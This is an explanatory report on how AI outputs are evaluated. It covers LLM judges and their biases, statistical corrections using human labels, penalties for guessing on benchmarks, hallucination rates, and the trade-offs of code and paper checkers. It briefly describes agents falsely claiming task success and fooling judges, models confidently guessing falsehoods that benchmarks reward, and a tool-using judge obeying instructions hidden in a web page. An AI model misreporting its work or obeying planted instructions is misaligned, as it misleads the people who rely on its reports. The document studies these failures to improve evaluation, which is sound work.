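Of these studies, only *DeepFact* measured how often its experts were wrong when they knew the subject and believed they had checked properly. In GDPval, agreement between graders is only indirect evidence of such errors. In First Proof, all 39 solutions came from the AI systems, so the number of flawed proofs that referees would pass is unknown. The organisers could estimate it by breaking one step in some of the human proofs and mixing these in with the AI solutions. Ten such proofs would add about 15 days of refereeing, at a day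 and a half each.

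## Using another model as the judge

Evaluators with thousands of outputs to score can't have an expert review each one, so they often use a judge model. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judge models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Whether that level of agreement is good enough depends on how the evaluator uses the verdicts.

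### Setting up a judge

The evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the task, the output and the criteria. In single grading, the judge scores one output or marks it right or wrong. In pairwise grading, it compares two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer.

Scores for single responses can be hard to interpret. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on such scoring without a reference. The judges' scores changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation. Pairwise grading makes differences easier to see, but the order of the two outputs can sway the judge. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order swapped and record a tie if the judge changes its choice.

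Swapping the order doesn't correct other biases. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite studies in which judges preferred longer answers and answers with lists, whatever their quality, and rated their own outputs above those of other models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* adds that judges may favor their own outputs partly because the text looks familiar, in which case a judge from another developer might share the bias.

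*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses three judge models from different developers. Each judge reads the case, a reference solution and the essay, and the essay receives the median of their scores. For each case, the judges also score the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A sound judge should give high marks to the correct solution and very low marks to the other two. Anyone who has a few reference answers can run this check in minutes.

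Taking the median of several judges' scores protects against one unusually harsh or lenient judge, but not against errors the judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised scoring model made 92 errors on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Three language models gave the same wrong verdicts 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

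A judge can also give the same score every time and still be wrong. A published figure for agreement with people may compare two different measurements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at how researchers use SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings that has become a standard test for judges. The human raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies had judge models rate summaries alone or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one study did not define the quality it asked about.

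### Judging questions that the judge cannot answer

A person who can't solve a problem may still recognise a wrong solution, and evaluators hope the same is true of models. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this on 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them, with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered every question, and the researchers collected three human verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers. They dropped the 14% of answers without a clear human verdict, then used five of the models as judges.

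They measured agreement between judges and people with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. These are the results for two of the judges in pairwise grading, where one answer in each pair was right and the other wrong:

| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
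|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, questions it could not answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it could answer | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it could not answer | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could answer. It seems to have done worse on the others mainly because it lacked the knowledge, rather than because they were harder to judge, since the expert's answer raised its kappa on them to 0.83. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did better with expert references than GPT-4o did without them. The two judges' rows in the table are not strictly comparable because each judge could answer a different set of questions, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same advantage on a common set of answers.

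The reference has to be correct, because a wrong one can be worse than none. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with the expert's. When Krumdick and colleagues made the expert's answer subtly wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. With references that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed, kappa was 0.61, nearly as good as with the expert's. An evaluator can therefore save time by having a model draft the references, but someone must check them. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of them were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

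The experiment may overstate how well judges do with references, because the people who marked the answers used the same expert solutions. If a solution was wrong, both the person and the judge would have used it to mark answers. The models are also old. Newer ones can answer more of these questions and should be better at judging answers to them, but evaluators will also use them on harder questions.

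In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found the same weakness in experiments in three languages. Judges tended to accept wrong answers without a reference, and adding one reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings. In a sample that people had also marked, these changes generally agreed with the human verdicts. The 85% is an extreme, but it is a good reason to follow Kranti and Vajjala's advice to compare a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before using it without them.

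### When judges are too lenient or too strict

Judges of computer-using agents are also too generous. *OSReward* (2026) found that they accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Even the strongest judges did so about twice as often. The judges relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss a failure when the agent ended by claiming success. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60 to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer.

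A reference can make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, people accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers and the judge model accepted 62%. The judge sometimes rejected correct answers for not being specific enough. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges comparing 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Mismatches with the reference therefore needed rechecking, although a match was good evidence that an answer was right.

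References help most when there is only one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving the judge a reference for such questions raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. When the judge assessed summaries, which can be good in many ways, the reference led it to flag correct sentences as errors, although the size of this effect depended on the scoring method.

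The bias can also vary with the material. The judge in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) scored translations 12 to 19 points too low in Indonesian, Korean and Bengali but only 2 points too low in Arabic, compared with a calibration based on human verdicts. Adding the same correction to all four languages would have given Arabic an unfair advantage.

### Why high agreement can still produce a wrong ranking

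Suppose a judge is right about a share *r* of a model's answers and wrong about the remaining 1 − *r*. If every mistake is accepting a wrong answer, the model's score is too high by 1 − *r*, and if every mistake is rejecting a right answer, it is too low by the same amount. Two models' scores can be off in opposite directions, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that the judge is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*).

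If a judge agrees with the correct grades on 88% of each model's answers, the measured gap between two models can be off by up to 24 points. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time could score 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time could score 68%. Judging more answers would not help, because these errors don't average out. To be sure of correctly ranking two models that are two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

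If the judge overrates every model by the same amount, the ranking is unaffected, but Dorner and colleagues give a reason to expect a distorted ranking when the models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of its answers are right. A model that gets the same 80 right and 10 of the others scores 90, because the judge also gives it credit for the 10 mistakes they share. A perfect model scores only 80. Among models that correctly answer every question the judge gets right, better models score lower.

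Real rankings are distorted less than this but can still be badly wrong. Dorner and colleagues scored the ten leading models of the time against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which got 79% of the MMLU exam questions right. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not reversed.

### Correcting the judge with a few labels

An evaluator can estimate the judge's bias by having people mark a random sample of the same model's answers. The estimator that Dorner and colleagues analyse, known as prediction-powered inference, adds this correction to the judge's average:

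$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

Here *s* is the true score of an answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and *s̃* is the judge's score. There are *N* answers with only the judge's verdict and *n* with both. Suppose people have labelled 200 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 136 | 4 | 140 |
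| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The judge passes 78% of the 200 labeled answers, but only 70% are right, so its score is 8 points too high. If it passes 80% of another 10,000 answers, the corrected score is 72%. The standard error of the corrected score is 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when using the 200 labels alone.

The correction can be improved by giving the judge less weight. The evaluator takes *λ* times the corrected score plus 1 − *λ* times the score from the labels alone, with

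$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

In this example *λ*\* is 0.134/(1.02 × 0.1716), or about 0.77. The estimate becomes 0.77 × 72% + 0.23 × 70%, or 71.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

A more intuitive method gives nearly the same number. Among the labelled answers, 87.2% of those the judge passed were right, as were 9.1% of those it rejected. Applying these shares to the 80% of unlabelled answers that the judge passed and the 20% it rejected gives 71.6%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, when the judge marks each answer right or wrong, an estimator based on this idea is equivalent to the best-weighted one in large samples.

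The gain depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. With the best weight, the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\dfrac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}}$$

Here *ρ*<sup>2</sup> is about 0.498, so *τ* is about 1.95, and the 200 labels give about as much precision as 390 would without the judge. Having the judge mark a million answers instead of 10,000 would raise *τ* only to 1.99.

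### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model is correct, then *ρ*<sup>2</sup> is at most one half, so using the judge saves at most half of the labels. No other unbiased estimator based on the same random samples of right-or-wrong verdicts can save more.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers. Someone who passed every answer without reading it would agree with the truth 90% of the time. A judge with the same 90% agreement makes 100 mistakes. Even if it catches all 100 wrong answers, it must reject 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Adding its verdicts to a set of correct labels would help at most as much as having 1.8 times as many labels. As models improve, a judge therefore needs higher agreement to remain useful.

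High agreement between a judge and the true labels doesn't guarantee that the judge reduces the number of labels needed. If a model is right 95% of the time and the judge passes a random 95% of its answers, the judge's verdicts match the true labels 90.5% of the time, and its pass rate equals the model's accuracy. But the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so just as many labels are needed as without the judge.

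The judge in the worked example does not meet the theorem's condition, because it agrees with the truth 88% of the time and the model is right only 70% of the time. A more general version covers a judge that makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the model, and limits the gain to 2/*ε*. Here *ε* is 12/30, so the limit is 5, but the actual gain is still below 2.

Dorner and colleagues saw this with real models too. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts helped less than doubling the number of labels would have, and often much less, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge give probabilities instead helped somewhat, but still less than doubling the labels when the judged model was as good as the judge.

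The limit matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model is right 70% of the time, and a judge assesses its answers with 99% accuracy, wrongly accepting as many as it wrongly rejects, then adding the judge's verdicts could make a set of labels as informative as one about 21 times larger. A judge might reach that accuracy on sudoku grids, but probably not on research-level answers.

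### Modelling the judge's error rates

Some newer methods estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then work backwards from its verdicts. The basic formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. If the judge rejects a share *x* of the answers, with recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*, the estimated share of wrong answers is

$$\hat w=\frac{x-F}{R-F}$$

In the worked example, the judge rejects 40 of 60 wrong answers and 4 of 140 right ones. The estimated share of wrong answers is (0.20 − 0.029)/(0.667 − 0.029), or 26.9%, which leaves 73.1% right. The standard error is about 3.3 points, no smaller than it would be without the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than this estimator in large samples.

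The Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when the labelled answers come from an easier test, where a higher share of answers are right, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both tests. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs labelled answers of the same kind as the ones it scores.

Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on another model's answers can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose the judge catches two thirds of version A's errors but nine tenths of version B's, and rejects 2.9% of right answers from both. A is right 70% of the time and B 75%, but the judge passes 78% of A's answers and 75.4% of B's, so the less accurate version scores higher. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A gives 70% for A and 66% for B, which widens A's false lead.

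Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He measured judges by *J*, which equals *R* − *F* and is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Another judge, Mistral Large, had a similar gap (0.38 and 0.09), so the gap can't all be due to Gemma favouring its own family. Sharing the error rates between the two models produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model before sharing anything, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

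Other methods allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses these rates to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the company in the worked example needs to know that fewer than 35% of the answers are wrong. If exactly 35% were wrong, the judge should reject about 0.667 × 35% + 0.029 × 65%, or 25.2%. Because the error rates are estimated from only 200 labels, the test requires a lower rejection rate, 21.3%, to keep the risk of wrongly certifying the model at 5%. The judge rejects 20%, so the model passes. It would fail a standard test on the 200 labels alone, because that test requires fewer than 29.5% of the labelled answers to be wrong, and 30% are.

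If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, a rejection rate below 24.5% would be enough. Most of the safety margin is therefore needed because the company has to estimate those rates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test is less powerful than versions of prediction-powered inference, but the test also shows how the judge errs, which helps in choosing a better judge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but only allows error rates within a range that the labelled sample makes plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the benefit of 10% more labels. Dividing the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were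 scarce. The method is slightly biased but less noisy, so the theorem about unbiased estimators doesn't apply to it. If the permitted range is wrong, having the judge mark more answers doesn't remove the bias.

All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels are wrong, the methods measure the judge's agreement with a person instead of its accuracy. The experts in *DeepFact*, for example, missed many planted errors when they worked alone. If a judge caught one of those errors, it would be counted as a false alarm in a calibration based on the experts' labels. Researchers can correct for this if they know the human error rates, but only if people and the judge make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when both find the same answers difficult.

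### Judges that can look for evidence

These results mostly concern judges that read what the evaluator gives them and reply. A judge that can search the web, run code or open files might find the correct answer itself, which would give it the reference that GPT-4o lacked. It might also be more reliable than the model it judges, and then the factor-of-two limit would not apply. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues for such judges, especially when the outcome depends on something outside the text, such as whether an agent changed a file.

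The evidence is mixed on whether judges are more accurate when they use tools or several rounds of checking. DeepFact-Eval, which searches for its own evidence, was far more accurate than conventional fact-checkers. But You et al. compared five judges that use these methods with three that only reason, and found no consistent advantage. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors, the best of the five scored 83.7% and the best reasoning-only judge scored 73.9%, but the other four did worse than all three reasoning-only judges. On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, the best of the five scored 66.7% and the best reasoning-only judge scored 67.7%.

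The comparison is inconclusive because the judges used different underlying models, and the benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers that can often be judged without outside evidence. A judge with tools can also fail in new ways. It may check the wrong claim, rely on a poor source, misread a result or obey instructions hidden in a web page, and its verdict may still look well supported.

An evaluator can check whether the tools are worth their cost by running the new judge on the same 200 labelled answers. Suppose it caught 55 of the 60 wrong answers instead of 40, and still rejected only 4 right ones. Combining the 200 labels with its verdicts on the other 10,000 answers would then give an estimate as precise as one from about 4.6 times as many labels alone, up from 1.95 times.

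## Balancing missed errors, false alarms and unanswered questions

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or decline, and a checker that is unsure about a piece of work can raise an alarm or let it pass. People describe both choices as a matter of caution, which makes them easy to confuse, but caution makes a model answer less often and a checker raise alarms more often.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

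Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score. Suppose two models answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model responds "I don't know" and the other guesses and gets 10 right. The model that guesses scores 70 and the other scores 60, despite the 30 wrong guesses.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still state plausible falsehoods in large part because benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. This was true of nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer rated fair that contained falsehoods. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in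 three attempts.

Some of these errors begin in a model's first stage of training, when it learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. Later training could teach it to decline instead, but a developer who wants high benchmark scores has a reason not to. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing.

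Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best strategy on a test scored this way. The proof doesn't show how much benchmark scores have influenced the training of any actual model, so this part of their explanation is plausible but untested.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and declining earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is *p* should answer only if its expected score is above zero:

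$$p-c(1-p)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 3, answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 75%. An answer at 90% confidence gains 0.6 points on average, and one at 60% loses 0.6. Under this rule, the model that guessed in the example scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20, and the model that declined still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the required confidence, so the penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (They print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They want each question to state the threshold, and they want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule, because a separate test of hallucination would do little if all the best-known rankings still rewarded guessing. If the threshold is unstated, each developer has to guess how cautious a model should be,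 and a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another.

Stating the threshold also lets an evaluator test whether the model follows it. The evaluator can ask the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, then check the questions the model answered at 50% but declined at 75%. If the model follows the thresholds, between 50% and 75% of those answers should be correct. This is more informative than the accuracy of all its answers at 50%, since many easy questions can hide reckless guesses on the hard ones.

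A company can work out its own penalty, *c*, from what answers are worth to it. If a right answer saves a clerk 10 minutes and a wrong one takes 30 minutes to correct, *c* is 3. This assumes that a declined question leaves the clerk no worse off, which may not hold if the model is slow to decline.

### Accuracy and guessing in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

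The table uses results for three models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. The last two rows apply heavier penalties to the same answers.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 58% | about 65% |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 11% | 50% |
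| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 2% | about 5% | about 17% |
| Net score (penalty 1) | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| Score with penalty 3 | about 42 | about 44 | about 13 |
| Score with penalty 9 | about 29 | about 16 | about −91 |

Opus 5.5 is best if wrong answers carry no penalty. Carbon is best at penalties of 1 and 3, and Argon overtakes it at about 4. Someone looking for ideas to check later might therefore prefer Opus 5.5, while someone who will act on the answers unchecked might prefer Argon, even though it leaves half the questions unanswered. The calculation assumes that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model told that the penalty was 9 might decline to answer more often, and Opus 5.5 would gain most from doing so.

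GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was also the second most accurate model, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it declines to answer, so it is not the share of its answers that are wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra gets 68% of the questions right, which was the highest accuracy before these two models came out, it gives wrong answers to about 19% of all questions, and about 22% of the answers it gives are wrong. The same calculation gives about 4% for Argon.

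The hallucination rate also misses lucky guesses, because they count as right answers. It covers different questions for each model, since a model that knows more has only the hardest questions left to get wrong. Those questions may be harder or easier for the model to recognise as beyond its knowledge.

Models with nearly the same net score can behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and about 19% incorrectly, while Argon answered 50% correctly and about 7.5% incorrectly. When Artificial Analysis revised the questions, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% while Astra's barely changed, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

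Some influential rankings have begun to take guessing into account. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its overall Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Despite its smaller weight, the hallucination part can still discourage guessing, because the rate is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly, so each wrong guess changes it a lot. If the index uses one minus the hallucination rate, a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate would need to be at least 77% sure of an answer to gain from one more guess.

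### Whether models can tell when to decline

A penalty only helps if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. The models could answer, report that the question was unclear or lacked information, or report that it was beyond their ability. Ren and colleagues used F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, to score how well each model recognised its own limits.

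More accurate models were not reliably better at recognising their limits. On questions that required knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash was right 32.3% of the time and GPT-4o 10.4%, but Gemini scored 29.0 for recognising its limits and GPT-4o scored 66.6. On reasoning questions, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored 0.0 for recognising its limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8.

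Despite that zero, the model may have declined some questions, but for the wrong reason. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained for reasoning tend to assume that a solution exists, so they attribute their failures to the question. A user would then waste time rewording a clear question when the model needed a calculator or a search engine. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the scores still show that the two abilities can move in opposite directions.

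Asking a model how sure it is may not help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a Qwen model answer 1,500 factual questions and state the probability that each answer was correct. Nearly all the stated probabilities were close to 100%. Given a right answer and a wrong one chosen at random, the stated probabilities ranked the right one higher 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Measuring confidence by how often 16 separate attempts gave the same answer raised this to 83%.

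Even the better measure was inconsistent. Suppose one question asks where the director of a certain film was born, and another names the director and asks for the birthplace. Anyone who can answer the first should be at least as sure of the second. The model was less confident about the easier question on 31% of such pairs.

Calibration, which means being right as often as one claims to be, isn't enough either. Matta and colleagues point out that a model which is right 80% of the time could attach 80% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. It would then answer everything at a threshold of 75% and nothing at 90%. A user who wants to rely on a threshold should therefore test it on questions with known answers and count how many wrong and right answers it removes.

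### Choosing between a thorough and a selective checker

Suppose a software company has 1,000 code changes to review, 50 of them faulty, and two automatic checkers to choose from. The thorough checker has 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, while the selective one has 60% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. A programmer needs 20 minutes to investigate each alarm.

| | Thorough checker | Selective checker |
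|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 45 | 30 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 190 | 19 |
| All alarms | 235 | 49 |
| Precision | 19% | 61% |
| Time spent on alarms | 78 hours | 16 hours |

The thorough checker finds 15 more faults but raises 186 more alarms, which take 62 hours, or just over four hours for each extra fault. If a fault that reaches customers creates two days of work for the company, the thorough checker is the better choice. If the code is an internal prototype whose faults take an hour to fix when someone runs into them, the selective checker is better.

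Someone choosing by overall accuracy would pick the selective checker in both cases, because it gives the right verdict on 961 of the 1,000 changes, while the thorough checker gives the right verdict on 805.

The company can also decide alarm by alarm. If finding a fault now instead of later saves time *V*, and looking into an alarm takes time *t*, then an alarm is worth looking into when its chance of being real is above *t*/*V*. With *t* at 20 minutes and *V* at four hours, that is about 8%. An alarm that is probably false can therefore still be worth looking into, although an answer with an 8% chance of being right is rarely worth giving.

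The base rate can change the choice even when the checkers stay the same. If *b* is the share of changes that are faulty, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, the time spent on each extra fault found by the thorough checker (1) instead of the selective one (2) is

$$t\left(1+\frac{(F_1-F_2)(1-b)}{(R_1-R_2)\,b}\right)$$

| Share of changes that are faulty | Precision, thorough | Precision, selective | Time per extra fault |
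|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 23% | 20 hours |
| 5% | 19% | 61% | 4.1 hours |
| 20% | 53% | 88% | 1.1 hours |

A thorough checker becomes less worthwhile as programmers, or the models that write code for them, make fewer mistakes, unless the remaining faults are more serious. The rate of mistakes is also likely to vary within the company's work. The company might run the thorough checker on changes from a new contractor or to the payment system, and the selective one on routine edits.

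The calculation assumes that programmers take every alarm equally seriously. When four out of five alarms are false, they may start to dismiss alarms after a glance. If they recognised only 60% of the real faults among the thorough checker's alarms, they would fix 27. They could fix 30 in less time by reading the selective checker's alarms carefully.

### Finding errors in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early test at OpenAI of the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT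 caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

The researchers could also adjust the trade-off without retraining the model. They generated many critiques of the same code and chose among them with a score that included a bonus for each problem mentioned. Raising the bonus favoured longer critiques, which missed fewer problems but raised more false alarms. A company that uses such a model can therefore partly control its recall and false-alarm rate through settings. The models in this experiment are several generations old, and planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the results are better evidence about the trade-off than about what reviewers can now achieve.

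OpenAI later used an automated reviewer to check its own programmers' code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) explains that the team let the reviewer miss somewhat more errors in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. Programmers changed their code in response to a little over half of the reviewer's comments.

This figure is often the best a company can get from ordinary use, but it isn't the same as precision. A programmer may ignore a correct comment because the fault is unimportant, or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one. The figure also doesn't measure recall. To estimate that, the company could collect past changes that later caused failures and run the reviewer on them as they stood at the time, though this would cover only the faults that somebody eventually noticed.

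A newer model isn't always better at reading code. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests answers to questions about software projects. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to answers that more often left out key facts. Such omissions would matter in a reviewer, although the test doesn't directly measure how well a model finds faults.

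### Finding errors in scientific papers

Scientific papers are harder to check than most code, because there is usually nothing to run. Three studies from 2025 give very different impressions of how well models check them.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues tested whether models could find 91 known errors in 83 published papers. Each error was serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so it raised about 16 alarms for each known error it found. The models also rarely found the same errors again when the researchers repeated the test.

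In *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues had language models insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims. Each tested model could then name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 did best, and its ten passages included the planted error 39.1% of the time. A reader who checked all ten in every paper would look at about 26 passages for each planted error found.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues built a checker on GPT-5 to find mistakes in published AI research papers. Experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

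Much of the gap between 6% and 83% comes from what counted as a real error. Son and colleagues gave credit only for errors on their list, so a genuine mistake that nobody had reported before counted as a false alarm. Bianchi and colleagues had experts judge whether each reported error was real. Their checker also looked for any objective mistake, such as a wrong sign in a formula or a number in the text that doesn't match the table, and most of what it found was minor. Minor mistakes are much more common than errors that would invalidate a paper, so the base rate alone would make precision higher when searching for them.

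An editor could therefore make good use of such a checker to clean up papers before publication, but has much less reason to rely on it to decide which papers to retract. The 83.2% figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, and recall on known serious errors was low in both of the other studies. All three studies tested models that are now more than a year old. Current models may well do better, but only a new test with known errors could show by how much.

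### Why the best solver may not be the best checker

Being good at a task helps a model check other models' work on it, so a high score on the task is one reason to choose a model as a checker. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judged answers much better when it could answer the question itself. Three other things also affect how many errors a checker finds.

A checker's usefulness depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and two other models check its work by answering the questions themselves and flagging every difference. Checker X gets 950 questions right, and its 50 wrong answers all match wrong answers from the first model, so it finds 50 of the 100 errors and raises no false alarms. Checker Y gets only 930 right, but its 70 mistakes are all on questions the first model got right,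 so it finds all 100 errors and raises 70 false alarms. Y is less accurate but has twice the recall, although X would still be the better choice if false alarms did enough harm.

Checking can also require a different skill from solving. A model solving a problem needs only one method that works and can avoid any step it finds difficult. To check someone else's solution, it has to follow their method and decide whether an unfamiliar step is wrong or just unusual. Comparing final answers won't expose a flawed argument that happens to reach the right result. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (Tyen et al., 2024) reports that the models tested could often fix a faulty chain of reasoning once shown where it went wrong, but were poor at locating the mistake. Those models are old too, but the result shows that a model able to produce a right answer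 may still fail to spot a wrong step.

The last is how readily the model raises an alarm. Two models with the same suspicions about a code change would differ greatly in recall if one reported everything above a 10% chance and the other reported only what was nearly certain. Scores for solving problems don't measure this, and neither does the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Argon's 4% comes from declining factual questions when it doesn't know the answer. As a code reviewer, it might miss faults because it reports too little, or it might raise many false alarms, and only a test on code would show which.

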